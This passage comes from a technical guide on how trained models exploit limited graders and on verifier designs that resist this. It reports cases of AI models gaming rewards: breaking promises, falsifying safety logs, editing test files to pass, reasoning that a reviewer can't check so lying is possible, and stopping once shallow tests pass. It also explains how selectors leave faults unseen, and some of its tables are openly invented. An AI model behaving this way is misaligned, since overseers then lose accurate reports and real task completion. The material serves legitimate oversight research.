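The direction of the two curves matters more than the size of the gap. If GPT-4o mini always scored answers 30 points too high, the curves would rise and fall together. A bias that changes with the policy could still separate them, for example if the stronger judge marked down a style that training had introduced. Yang and colleagues therefore looked at the individual criteria and the answers. In almost all of the disagreements, the training judge accepted what the stronger one rejected. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

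The researchers then changed the reward by dropping a random part of every rubric at each step. They scored all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria. The table shows averages over steps 400 to 600 for the 8-billion-parameter policy, in percent or percentage points.

| Measure | Medical, all criteria | Medical, about half dropped | Science, all criteria | Science, about half dropped |
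|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge's score | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Proxy-gold gap | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Criteria that only the training judge accepted | 40.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 29.5 |
| Full-rubric reward on the training tasks | 98.0 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 95.7 |

The last row shows that dropping criteria didn't prevent the policy from learning the training task. The improvement in the other rows suggests that the fixed rubric was part of the problem, since a shortcut that satisfies one criterion earns no reward on steps where that criterion is dropped. But each condition had only one run, and the medical improvement is small enough to be chance.

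In the science result with all criteria in use, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. Every late answer reached the output cap, so some of that fall may come from answers that stopped midway. An auditor who finds this pattern should repeat the run with a higher cap before attributing the fall to the judge.

Both judges in these experiments graded the same answers, so the gap reflects how well they judged, not how much they could see. A team whose training judge sees only a truncated report can separate these two effects by adding a third grader, which is the same judge given the whole report. These scores for the invented policy are out of 100.

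| Grader | Step 100 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Training judge, first 2,000 tokens | 62 | 78 |
| Training judge, whole report | 60 | 66 |
| Stronger judge, whole report | 52 | 54 |

The proxy-gold gap grows from 10 points to 24. The difference between the first two rows grows by 10 points, and the difference between the last two by 4. Most of the growth therefore comes from the missing text, provided that the training judge can still find faults in a 6,000-token report. (A paired-discrimination test at that length will show whether it can.)

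### Compare the text on either side of the cut

The regrading can't show whether the endings got worse or stayed the same while the openings improved. To find out, the team can divide each report into three parts and ask reviewers to count the claims in each part that the sources don't support. Reviewers shouldn't know which policy wrote a passage or where in the report it came from.

The last column of this table comes from a second training run, in which the judge read 4,000 tokens. All the figures are invented.

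| Unsupported claims per 1,000 tokens | Before training | Judge reads 2,000 | Judge reads 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens 1–2,000 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Tokens 2,001–4,000 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| Tokens 4,001–6,000 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.1 |

In the first run, the rate inside the judge's view fell from 4.0 to 1.5. Outside it, the average went from 4.75 to 4.9. The useful figure is the difference between these two changes:

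(4.9 − 4.75) − (1.5 − 4.0) = 2.65.

Subtracting the starting values matters because the endings were already worse before training. In this example, training improved the openings and barely changed the endings. If the rate outside the view had risen to 8, the team would have a more serious problem, perhaps because the policy had moved effort from the endings to the openings.

Even a large difference doesn't prove that the cut caused it. Openings may be easier to improve, so training with a judge that reads everything might also improve them first.

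### Move the cut-off point

The second run tests the cause directly by changing only the judge's reading limit. The starting model, prompts, output cap, KL penalty and number of steps stay the same.

The middle part of the report is the most informative, because only the second judge, which has the longer limit, can read it. Its rate of unsupported claims is 4.6 with the short limit and 1.9 with the long one, while the other two parts hardly differ between runs. The point where the text changes from careful to careless has moved with the limit, which is good evidence that the model adapted to the grader.

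A rate of 1.9 in both runs would count against adaptation, because the improvement would have spread past the cut without the judge reading that far. The limit would have made no difference to the middle part. A rate of 4.6 in both runs would also count against adaptation, but only if the second judge can detect unsupported claims between tokens 2,001 and 4,000. If it can't, the longer limit added text but no useful pressure, and the test has failed.

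Training runs vary by chance, so the team should repeat each condition. With three runs of each, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six results come from the short limit. If the limit has no effect, the chance that all three short-limit runs have higher rates than all three long-limit runs is 1 in 20.

One variation is to continue training two copies of the finished policy for a few hundred steps, one with the old limit and one with the new. This takes less compute than a full run, but a policy whose outputs have become very uniform may change slowly, so a negative result is weak evidence. Another variation is to show the judge the last 2,000 tokens instead of the first 2,000. The judge reads the same amount in both conditions, so a difference in length can't affect its accuracy.

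These runs can also test a forecast made before training. If the auditor predicted that the model would announce nonexistent checks, based on the high exposure of such announcements, the checks should be missing after token 2,000 in the first run and after token 4,000 in the second.

### A habit or a belief about the grader

A model can pass the moved-window test in two ways. Training may have reinforced reports with careful openings until the model writes them by default, without representing a grader. Or the model may infer how someone will grade its output and write accordingly.

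Whether the model has learned a habit or is acting on its beliefs about the grader matters after training. A habit will tend to persist wherever the model writes similar reports, so an auditor can find it with ordinary samples. A model that acts on its beliefs about the grader may write careful endings whenever it expects an auditor to read them.

The obvious check is to tell the model in the prompt that someone will read the whole report. If the endings improve, the model can adjust them to its audience, though it may be doing so to please the user. If the endings don't improve, the behaviour looks more like a habit. Neither result is very reliable, because a capable model may treat the statement as a test.

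In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI study reward-seeking, a model's tendency to adjust its behaviour to what it believes its grader rewards. They developed a method that changes this belief by fine-tuning the model on thousands of synthetic articles, memos and textbook passages about a fictional world, instead of putting the information in the prompt. The documents describe what the grader rewards but never show a model acting on it, so the model can't imitate an example.

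Changing the belief about the grader alone gave misleading results. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership also changed its behaviour when the documents described the wishes of a different party, because it inferred that the leadership would want the same thing. The researchers therefore train two copies of the model and set the grader against another party in both. The measure is

grader gap = rate_f(G_f, D_¬f) − rate_f(G_¬f, D_f).

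Here f is a feature of the output, such as a particular way of writing a loop in Python. In the first copy's documents, the grader G favors f and the other party D favors its opposite. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the first copy produces f in 80% of its outputs and the second in 30%, the grader gap is 50 points. A positive gap means that the model tends to follow the grader's preference over D's.

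### What happened during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which trained capabilities without any safety training. The researchers used three harmless coding-style choices and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. They fine-tuned 36 models per checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

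The average grader gap rose from the early to the late checkpoints against all three other parties. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so the rise is probably not because the model became more sensitive to the documents in general. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

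They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it needed that tool to finish the task. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these two preferences. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
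|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A change from 50% to 60% is easier to produce than one from 89% to 99%, so the researchers prefer to compare most of their results in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). On that scale, the gap in this table grows from about 0.75 to 4.2. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify safety logs.

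The late checkpoint was already breaking its promises about as often before the fine-tuning, so the 87% doesn't mean that the documents taught it to. The large change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. Both early copies broke their promises much less often than the early checkpoint did before fine-tuning, perhaps because documents about honesty made honesty more salient. The gap between copies is therefore more informative than either copy's rate alone.

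To check that the method measures what it should, the researchers tested it on models whose training was known. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models to cheat on coding tasks by changing the test files. On short Python tasks, the model based on gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The model based on Kimi K2.5 had a gap of 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. Redwood's independent impression was that the gpt-oss-120b model had taken up cheating more strongly.

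A further check gave less clear results. The researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to the model's weak training, which is plausible because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader.

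The rise during training was observed in one run of one model family, mostly on short coding tasks. In a new model, a gap near zero is also hard to interpret, because the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs, or the model may not recall them during the task. A team that uses the method should test recall during the actual tasks as well as with direct questions.

### Grader awareness in Anthropic's system cards

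Anthropic has looked for signs that its models think about graders during ordinary training. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a public report on tests of the model, describes early versions that reasoned about what a grader would check when nothing in the task mentioned one. While adding a post to a business's scheduling tool, one version listed what the grader "probably checks". Anthropic saw no clear cases of such explicit reasoning in the final model.

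A model might also represent a grader without writing about it. Anthropic sampled tens of thousands of training episodes, recorded the model's internal activity at 50 random tokens in each, and used another model to translate that activity into short descriptions. In about 5% of episodes, the descriptions indicated awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned. In 0.5% of all episodes, including those whose prompts mentioned grading, the model appeared to be trying to game the grader. Anthropic considers these results preliminary and doesn't trust the method to give precise rates.

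Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, reports that grader awareness increased during training, varied between coding environments, and was lower in deployment settings. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, reports grader awareness in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where the risk of gaming the grader was high, with 6% exploitative. These figures aren't comparable with the 5% for Opus 4.8, which covers a much broader sample of training.

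In this case Anthropic went beyond counting and suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader. According to Højmark and colleagues, this altered the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. The representation therefore influenced what the model did, which mentions of a grader alone would not have shown, because the model might have acted the same way without thinking about one.

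Counting mentions can also miss reasoning that a model doesn't write down. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya counted how often o3 reasoned about oversight and reward that were not part of its task. On the log-falsification task, the rate fell from 54.9% late in capabilities training to 2.7% in the released model, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it.

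### Beliefs about what the grader can see

The synthetic documents changed the models' beliefs about their graders' preferences, but not about what the graders could see. An experiment testing the effect of a grader's limited view would have to keep its preferences the same and change only which part of the work it can see.

There are signs that models reason about what a grader can check. In one test described in the Opus 4.8 card, a version without the usual safeguards had to trade off two requirements and favoured the one that was easier to check, reasoning that the grader probably couldn't verify the other. The OpenAI researchers quote o3 concluding that a review board "can't check" its answers, so it could lie, and then raising the concern that a hidden evaluation might compare them. These are individual transcripts, and nobody tested whether changing the models' beliefs about the checks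 would change their actions.

Fu, a practitioner, describes similar reasoning in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*. According to Fu, some agents guessed which tests an evaluation would run, wrote a couple of easy ones and stopped as soon as these passed, leaving edge cases uncovered and the real requirement unmet. They hadn't tampered with any tests, so a monitor looking for cheating would have found nothing. Forcing the agents to continue, or fine-tuning them on better examples, helped a good deal.

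Fu gives no measurements of his own, so his account can't show how common this is. It also doesn't establish the cause. An agent might stop early because it expects a shallow check, or because shallow checks during training rewarded early stopping and made it a habit. A team could record how often agents stop right after their own first test passes, and how many of those solutions fail a thorough hidden test. It could then train two copies, one with shallow tests and one with thorough tests, to see whether the stopping point depends on how thorough the tests actually are.

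Experiments that vary what models are told about observation come closer to testing whether a model has adapted to its grader. *Truthgate* (2026) gives coding agents impossible tasks and measures the effect of telling them that someone will watch their work, and whether cheating moves to a channel described as unwatched. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) varies the description of the observer in 100 debate sessions between AI agents. In neither study is a model told that its observer can read only part of a long output.

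The contrastive method could fill this gap with different documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader reads only the first 2,000 tokens of a report and users go straight to the last 2,000. The second copy's documents swap the two. Both parties want accurate reports in both versions. For each copy, let d be the rate of unsupported claims in the last 2,000 tokens minus the rate in the first 2,000. The measure is then

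view gap = d (grader reads the start) − d (grader reads the end).

Suppose the first copy makes 5.0 unsupported claims per 1,000 tokens at the end and 3.0 at the start, so d is 2.0. The second makes 3.4 at the end and 4.2 at the start, so d is −0.8. The view gap is therefore 2.8, which means the model makes fewer unsupported claims in the part it expects the grader to read. A model that prioritized its users would have a negative gap, because it would make fewer of these claims in the part they read.

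A view gap near zero would be weak evidence that the model hasn't adapted to its grader unless the copies could recall the supposed reading limits while writing a report. The team should also try the method on a model deliberately trained to neglect whatever its grader can't see. If the view gap is near zero for that model too, the test isn't sensitive enough to rule out adaptation in any other model.

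## Choose a remedy: more room, selected evidence or a grader that can look

A team that has found its grader's limit can lengthen the grader's context window, select evidence for it, let it search for evidence itself, or replace it with a program that reads the result. Most research on these remedies measures the grader's accuracy, and much less measures how a model behaves after training on the improved grader's verdicts.

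### More room

Engineers can extend a model's context window without retraining it by using YaRN, which rescales the numbers that mark each token's position so that a longer text stays within the range the model learned. Tang and colleagues used it to extend Con-J-Qwen2-7B, a judge with a 32,000-token window, to 128,000 tokens, and also tried ordinary fine-tuning on long texts. Both methods helped somewhat on long inputs, but they made the judge clearly worse on the short answers in RewardBench, and its verdicts at 128,000 tokens were strongly biased by length.

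The researchers examined the attention patterns of existing judges and found that the judges failed to connect an answer with the relevant passages of the source. A longer context window gives such a judge more text but doesn't train it to make that connection. LongRM, the researchers' method, trains judges to do this in two stages.

The first stage requires correct verdicts on very long sources, which even strong models can't reliably supply. The researchers therefore build long examples from short ones:

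1. They find the passages of a long source that matter for the verdict and set the rest aside.
2. A strong model judges the answers against those passages alone.
3. They put the other passages back until the source reaches the target length, and keep the verdict.
4. They fine-tune the judge on these examples, mixed with ordinary short preference data to preserve its existing skills.

If step 1 misses a passage that contradicts an answer, the verdict will be wrong and the judge will learn to ignore that kind of passage.

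The second stage deals with explanations that contradict their verdicts. Several strong models score each answer separately. The explanation behind the most widely shared score becomes the good example, and explanations behind outlying scores become the bad ones. A variant of DPO then increases

log σ(β(a₊ − a₋) − γ),

where a₊ is the average log-probability per token that the judge gives the good example, a₋ is the same average for the bad ones, β scales the difference, and γ is a margin by which the good example should lead.

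The table shows average scores on Long-RewardBench, which includes both choosing between two answers and ranking several. Random guessing would score 37.5. The last column shows accuracy on RewardBench, which uses short inputs.

| Judge | Before | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | Short inputs, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Con-J-Qwen2-7B | 27.5 | 38.6 | 43.7 | 84.4 → 84.3 |
| Selene-Mini-8B | 32.8 | 36.1 | 37.8 | 82.1 → 82.4 |
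| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.0 | 35.7 | 40.5 | 70.6 → 73.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.3 | 38.6 | 43.9 | 81.5 → 78.1 |

Training improved the judges a lot, but they started below chance, largely because they often produced unreadable verdicts before training. Qwen3-8B gained 12.6 points and finished only 6.4 points above chance. On pairs, where guessing scores 50%, it reached 52% at 8,000 tokens, 56% at 16,000 and 53% at 32,000. It reached 87% at 128,000 tokens, but the mix of tasks is different at that length. Training each judge took at most 36 hours on eight A100 processors, so trying the method takes little compute, but a team whose inputs are around 16,000 tokens will probably gain little from it.

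Tang and colleagues also tested whether the improved judge helps train another model. For each of 4,000 long prompts, a model wrote two answers, the judge picked one, and the model learned to reproduce it. The model improved on a set of long-text tasks, while a short-context judge's picks gave no effective guidance. This is encouraging, but the model learned from one fixed set of choices and had little chance to find the judge's weaknesses.

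Some newer models can read a whole agent run without special training. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 models complete recordings of agents operating a computer, with up to hundreds of screenshots in one request. The best configuration correctly judged whether the agent had completed a subgoal in 94.1% of cases, close to a human annotator's 95.6%. It was much worse at recognising impossible subgoals, with an F1 score of 62 against 92. The cost works out at about $0.82 per run for the largest model and $0.05 for the smallest, which judged 91.2% of subgoals correctly.

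The team couldn't run the same test on Claude, Gemini or open models, because requests of up to 500 megabytes caused errors about file size, image count or context length. How much a grader can take in therefore depends on the service as well as the model. Giving a grader more room also lets padding keep raising the score of longer answers, so any length bias needs correcting first.

### A reference answer instead of the source

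*S2L-RM*, a 2024 workshop paper by Chen, Liu and colleagues, keeps the grader's input short. A factual verifier first selects the answers that are close enough to a reference answer to fall within what the paper calls a trust region. A short-context reward model then scores them using a short version of the question, the reference and the answer, without the long source. The paper reports accurate preference labels in preliminary experiments.

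Using a short reference in place of a long source can greatly reduce how much a reward model has to read. If eight answers concern the same 60,000-token source, a reward model that reads the source each time processes 480,000 tokens of it. With a 400-token reference, it processes 3,200 tokens instead. Someone still has to produce the reference, but the reward model can reuse it for every later answer to the same question.

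The reference then limits what the grader can reward. Suppose a reference summary of a contract leaves out the termination clause. An answer that correctly describes the clause may fall outside the trust region, and the reward model can't distinguish it from an answer that invents a clause, so training would discourage both. The method suits questions with a short, settled answer better than open-ended reports.

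### Choose screenshots for each criterion

Judges of computer-use agents differ in which screenshots they read. The judge from the WebVoyager benchmark takes all of them, or the last 30 if there are too many, and doesn't receive the list of actions. WebJudge ranks screenshots by relevance to the task and keeps the top few. Other judges read only the last few screenshots.

In April 2026, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, introduced the Universal Verifier, which ranks the screenshots separately for each criterion. It works roughly as follows:

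1. A model writes the criteria from the task alone, so the agent's behaviour can't influence them.
2. It scores every screenshot for relevance to every criterion.
3. It keeps the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and extracts evidence from them.
4. It scores the criteria once from the action log and again with the screenshots, which exposes claims the screenshots don't support.
5. It looks for harmful side effects that no criterion covers.
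6. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

Suppose an agent has to book a flight under $300 with a window seat, and it picks the seat at step 25 of 100. A judge that reads only the last 30 screenshots never sees the seat map. Ranking all the screenshots by their relevance to the whole task might select mostly lists of fares, while ranking them separately for each criterion reserves places for screenshots that show the seat.

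The table compares the judges' verdicts with human verdicts on two sets of runs. The researchers' own experts labelled one set of 140, and outside annotators labelled the other 106. The acceptance gap is the share of successful runs that the judge accepts minus the share of failed runs that it accepts. If accepted runs earn a reward of 1 and rejected runs earn 0, the gap is how much more a successful run earns on average than a failed one.

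| Judge and model | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Acceptance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *140 runs* | | | |
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.46 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.45 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.36 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.67 |
| *106 runs* | | | |
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 60% | 12% | 0.28 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 28% | 18% | 0.54 |
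| WebJudge, o4-mini | 40% | 12% | 0.48 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% | 0.45 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% | 0.61 |

The paper's headline result is that false acceptances fall from at least 45% to near zero, but this compares judges built on different models. When both judges use GPT-5.2, the rate falls from 10% with WebVoyager's judge to 1% with the Universal Verifier on the first set, and from 28% to 8% on the second. These improvements are still substantial. The main drawback is that the Universal Verifier rejects almost a third of successful runs.

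False acceptances matter most when success is rare. Suppose an agent succeeds in 100 of 1,000 runs. At the rates from the first set, the Universal Verifier would reward 68 successes and 9 failures. WebVoyager's judge with GPT-5.2 would reward 56 successes and 90 failures, so most of its rewards would go to failed runs.

Rosset and colleagues credit the advantage to their handling of screenshots, but their verifier also has better criteria and a separate check for side effects. They estimate that good criteria alone accounted for about half of the improvement in agreement with people. Testing the same criteria with different ways of selecting screenshots would show how much the selection adds. The main results cover the verifier's accuracy but not training an agent on its scores.

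### Let the judge open the recording

An agentic judge gets the recording as a folder of files and chooses which screenshots to open. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) compared such judges with direct judges, which receive the entire run in one request. People recorded themselves doing pairs of nearly identical tasks. Swapping the instructions within a pair turns a successful recording into a failed one that looks just as complete. In one case, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing, colouring and exporting a pentagon.

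The table gives results on the benchmark's 528 hardest items. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on successful runs and the accuracy on failed runs, so guessing scores 50%. The median recording in the whole benchmark has 121 steps, with one screenshot per step.

| Model | Direct | Agentic | Screenshots opened by the agentic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% | 11.9 |
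| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% | 30.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 69.5% | 64.6% | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% | 1.0 |

Access to tools isn't enough if the model doesn't use them well. GPT-5.5 gained 12 points while opening about a tenth of the screenshots. Qwen 3.6 27B lost 7, mainly because it accepted only 75% of the successful runs as an agentic judge, compared with 94% as a direct one. Gemma 4 31B opened one screenshot on average, the minimum its instructions asked for, and did slightly worse than guessing.

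However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools. To fit everything into one request, the researchers shrank the direct judges' screenshots to 512×332 pixels, about 8% of the pixels on a 1920×1080 screen. For the Qwen models and Gemini 3.1 Pro, they also merged four frames into one image. GPT-5.5 may have improved because it saw sharper pictures. Giving the direct judge the same full-size screenshots that the agentic judge opened would separate the two effects.

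The hard items may also have put the agentic judges at a disadvantage, because Lù and colleagues picked items that three other agentic judges often got wrong. This selection can't fully explain Qwen 3.6 27B's result, since it also did slightly worse with tools on the easier items (93.6%, against 96.0% without them).

The software that runs the judge can matter as much as the model. Qwen 3.6 27B scored 72% in one agent program, Codex, and 51% in another, OpenHands, so a team has to test the model and software it plans to use together. Judging a recording cost an average of $0.40 with GPT-5.5 and $0.11 with GPT-5.4 mini.

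In a separate test, a judge given only the instruction and the final screenshot scored 49%, which is a reason for caution about judging a run only by its end. These recordings are deliberate near misses, so a final screenshot may be more useful for ordinary failures such as crashes.

### Inspect the application itself

A recording may not contain the evidence the grader needs. For example, if an agent edits a document without saving it, no screenshot will show what is in the file. Two papers from October 2026, both called VeriCUA (CUA stands for computer-use agent), describe verifiers that inspect the application after the agent has finished.

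*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has the verifier explore the environment before it writes any criteria, for example to find out where an app stores its notes. The verifier then chooses checks such as taking a new screenshot, reading a file or querying a database. It does not accept the agent's own statement that it has finished as evidence. One reading of stored data can confirm a requirement, but the verifier needs two separate refutations to mark it as failed. If neither rule applies, it abstains.

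The researchers compared this with a judge built on the same model that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. The share of failed runs accepted fell from 15% to 8% on Android phone tasks, from 28% to 14% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, and from 25% to 5% on scientific software. The share of successful runs accepted rose from 70% to 88% on the phone tasks, but fell from 75% to 71% on OSWorld and stayed at 60% on the scientific software.

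Access to stored data was especially useful. On the phone tasks, a version limited to the screen settled 45% of cases, and adding code tools raised this to 82%. False acceptances stayed at 3 out of 41. One verification took 97 seconds and about 39,000 tokens.

The verifier still abstained on 18% to 30% of runs, depending on the benchmark. Sun and colleagues count these abstentions as failures. A training run that does the same will penalise good work the verifier couldn't confirm.

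A grader that has only a recording can't find anything the recording doesn't contain, however much it explores. On 284 hard recordings, the verifier was right 70.4% of the time, compared with 57.0% for the same model in a single call. But a single call to Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7% on those recordings and beat the verifier on the full set of 1,019, 89.7% to 87.2%. Exploration used roughly 350,000 tokens per recording, about ten times as many as three simpler judges combined. For a team with only recordings, a stronger judge is the better first thing to try.

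### Did the agent improve too?

The second *VeriCUA* paper (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the better test of this question because its verifier supplied the reward for training an agent.

Their verifier has two parts. The Judge reads the agent's actions and most recent screenshots, writes three to five criteria, and marks each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved. It can send the unresolved ones to the Probe, a separate model that operates the live application for up to 15 steps and reports what it finds. The Judge may do this twice. The researchers trained only the Judge, first on about 1,270 correct verifications by a larger model and then by reinforcement learning with these rewards:

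| Judge's verdict | Without the Probe | With the Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |

An unresolved or unreadable verdict earns −1.0. Let p be the Judge's chance of being right without the Probe and q its chance with it. The expected rewards are 1.7p − 0.7 and q − 0.3, so using the Probe pays when

q > 1.7p − 0.4.

If the Probe always settles the question (q = 1), the Judge should use it whenever p is below about 82%. A team can move this threshold by changing the rewards, for instance if false acceptances are particularly harmful.

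On OSWorld, the trained Judge agreed with the official result 82.0% of the time, up from 73.7% before training. Without the Probe, the trained Judge agreed 74.1% of the time, so inspecting the application added about 8 percentage points.

The researchers then trained a 4-billion-parameter agent with GRPO, changing only the source of the reward. The table counts the tasks that each agent solved at least once in four attempts. (The counts follow from the paper's percentages.)

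| Reward | Training tasks (206) | New tasks with several applications (74) | All (280) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 110 | 13 | 123 |
| ZeroGUI, a judge of recorded screenshots | 112 | 15 | 127 |
| VeriCUA, untrained Judge | 113 | 15 | 128 |
| VeriCUA, trained Judge | 115 | 17 | 132 |

The order is what one would hope for, but the differences are small. The agent trained with the best verifier solved nine more tasks than it did before training and five more than the agent trained with the screenshot judge. The largest difference between two rows is 3.2 percentage points, while the margin of error is about 8 points if the agents' results are treated as independent samples. The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because the agents attempted the same tasks, but the researchers would need to repeat the training runs to show that the gain is real.

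It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the better view. During the agent's training, the trained Judge called the Probe in only 4.3% of cases, so almost all rewards were based on the action history and recent screenshots. The trained Judge matched the official results more often than the untrained one (81.4% against 77.8%) and missed fewer successes, which alone could explain the better agent. Training another agent with the same Judge but the Probe switched off would show whether the Probe contributed.

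The trained Judge still disagreed with the official result in 18.6% of cases, and its false-negative rate was 4.6%. Most of the disagreements were therefore failed runs that earned a reward, an error a policy can exploit. Wang, Lu and colleagues measured how many tasks the agent solved, but not whether it left fewer hidden faults, such as unsaved files.

### Read the final state with a program

A program can check a result directly, for instance by opening the saved spreadsheet and reading cell B7. In *OpenComputer* (May 2026), Wei, Ma and colleagues built such checks for 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. Their programs read saved files and application databases, and use the automation interfaces of browsers and office software.

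The programs agreed with human verdicts on 113 of 120 completed runs. An LLM judge agreed on only 95, even though it picked the relevant steps from the action log, studied their screenshots and could request more. Its mistakes often involved tiny visual differences, such as two values typed into one cell instead of two neighbouring cells.

Most of the programs' advantage came from debugging. Before repairs, their verdicts matched people's about 85% of the time, only six points above the LLM judge's rate. To find errors, the researchers ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared each program's verdict with an LLM's. The verdicts differed on 159 tasks, and the program was wrong on 76 of them. An automatic procedure repaired 68 of the 76, and agreement with people rose to 94%. A team that doesn't test its checks on real runs shouldn't expect 94% agreement.

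Official benchmark programs also make mistakes. Sun and colleagues examined 28 OSWorld runs that their verifier had accepted but the official program had marked as failures, and concluded that the program was wrong in about 18.

Programs have trouble judging appearance. A program can confirm that a diagram contains two boxes and an arrow, but may be unable to tell whether the arrow visibly connects them. Wei and colleagues left 17 tasks with visual criteria out of the benchmark, so the comparison somewhat favours programs.

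A final-state check also doesn't measure how the agent reached the result. Wang, Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent can reach the right result by unacceptable means, and that an agent that fails at the first subgoal gets the same zero as one that fails at the ninth. The check misses side effects too, unless someone designed it to cover them. For example, a program that only verifies a new calendar entry won't detect an email the agent sent to the whole company.

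### The selector becomes the new view

Most of these remedies replace a fixed cutoff with a selector, summariser or search routine that determines what the grader sees.

Unlike a fixed cut, which hides the same part of every output, a selector hides whatever it classifies as irrelevant. That depends on the output, so a policy can influence what stays hidden. The selector's blind spots are also harder for an auditor to find.

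Each system has its own version of this problem. Ranking screenshots by criterion can miss an unrequested purchase because no criterion covers it, so Rosset and colleagues added a separate search for side effects. In *AgentHorizon*, GPT-5.5 recognised and correctly classified only 24% of harmful side effects, compared with more than 70% of the other two types of failure. Wang, Lu and colleagues' Judge decides from recent screenshots whether to use the Probe, so an agent that always ends on a convincing screen may avoid inspection. When the Probe is used, the Judge receives only selected findings, without the instructions the Probe gave the application. The Judge is also instructed to accept the Probe's assessment unless the images clearly contradict it.

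The chance of catching a fault is

chance that the selector delivers it × chance that the judge then recognises it.

If the selector delivers 90% of faults and the judge recognizes 90% of those it receives, the grader catches 81% of faults. If training shifts the faults to places where the selector delivers only 30% of them, the grader catches 27%, even with an equally good judge. None of the experiments with these verifiers tested whether a policy learns to do this. In Wang, Lu and colleagues' run, the trained Judge's lead over the untrained one shrank only slightly, from 4.2 points in the first half of training to 3.2 in the second, but one exploit could grow without much changing the overall agreement rate.

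A team can measure the two factors separately by planting faults, logging everything the selector passes on, and counting how often each fault reaches the judge. Some of the planted faults should match no criterion. The team can also use these logs to regrade a sample with the full record during training.

Adding a few random screenshots to the selected ones makes it harder to predict what the judge will see. With 5 random screenshots from a run of 121, the judge has a 4% chance of seeing a fault that appears in one screenshot and a 60% chance of seeing a fault that stays visible for 20. The random screenshots therefore help catch lasting side effects but not brief ones.

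### Matching the remedy to the work

The recommendations in the table start with the option that could work with the fewest resources. The evidence for selection by criterion comes from screenshots, so applying it to long reports is an extrapolation.

| Work to grade | Length | Small budget | Larger budget | Main weakness to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer or report | Within the judge's usable context | A small judge reads all of it | A stronger judge reads all of it | Length bias |
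| Answer about a long document | Source exceeds usable context | Short-context scoring with a reference answer | A newer long-context judge with the full source | Correct facts missing from the reference |
| Long report | Exceeds usable context | Passages selected for each criterion | A judge that can search the report and its sources | Faults that match no criterion |
| Agent run with a checkable result | Any | A program that reads the final state | The program, plus an agentic judge on a sample | Side effects and unacceptable routes |
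| Recorded agent run | Few screenshots | One call with full-size images | One call to a stronger judge | Evidence missing from the recording |
| Recorded agent run | Hundreds of screenshots | Screenshots selected for each criterion | A strong agentic judge | Screenshots that the judge never opens |
| Slides, diagrams or designs | Any | Full-size images and close-ups | The same, with people checking a sample | Small visual faults |

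Suppose a team is training an agent to do office work, and each run produces about 120 screenshots. The team plans 200 updates of 256 runs each, or 51,200 runs, and has $5,000 for grading. A program can check the saved file in 90% of the tasks. The other 10% concern the layout of slides.

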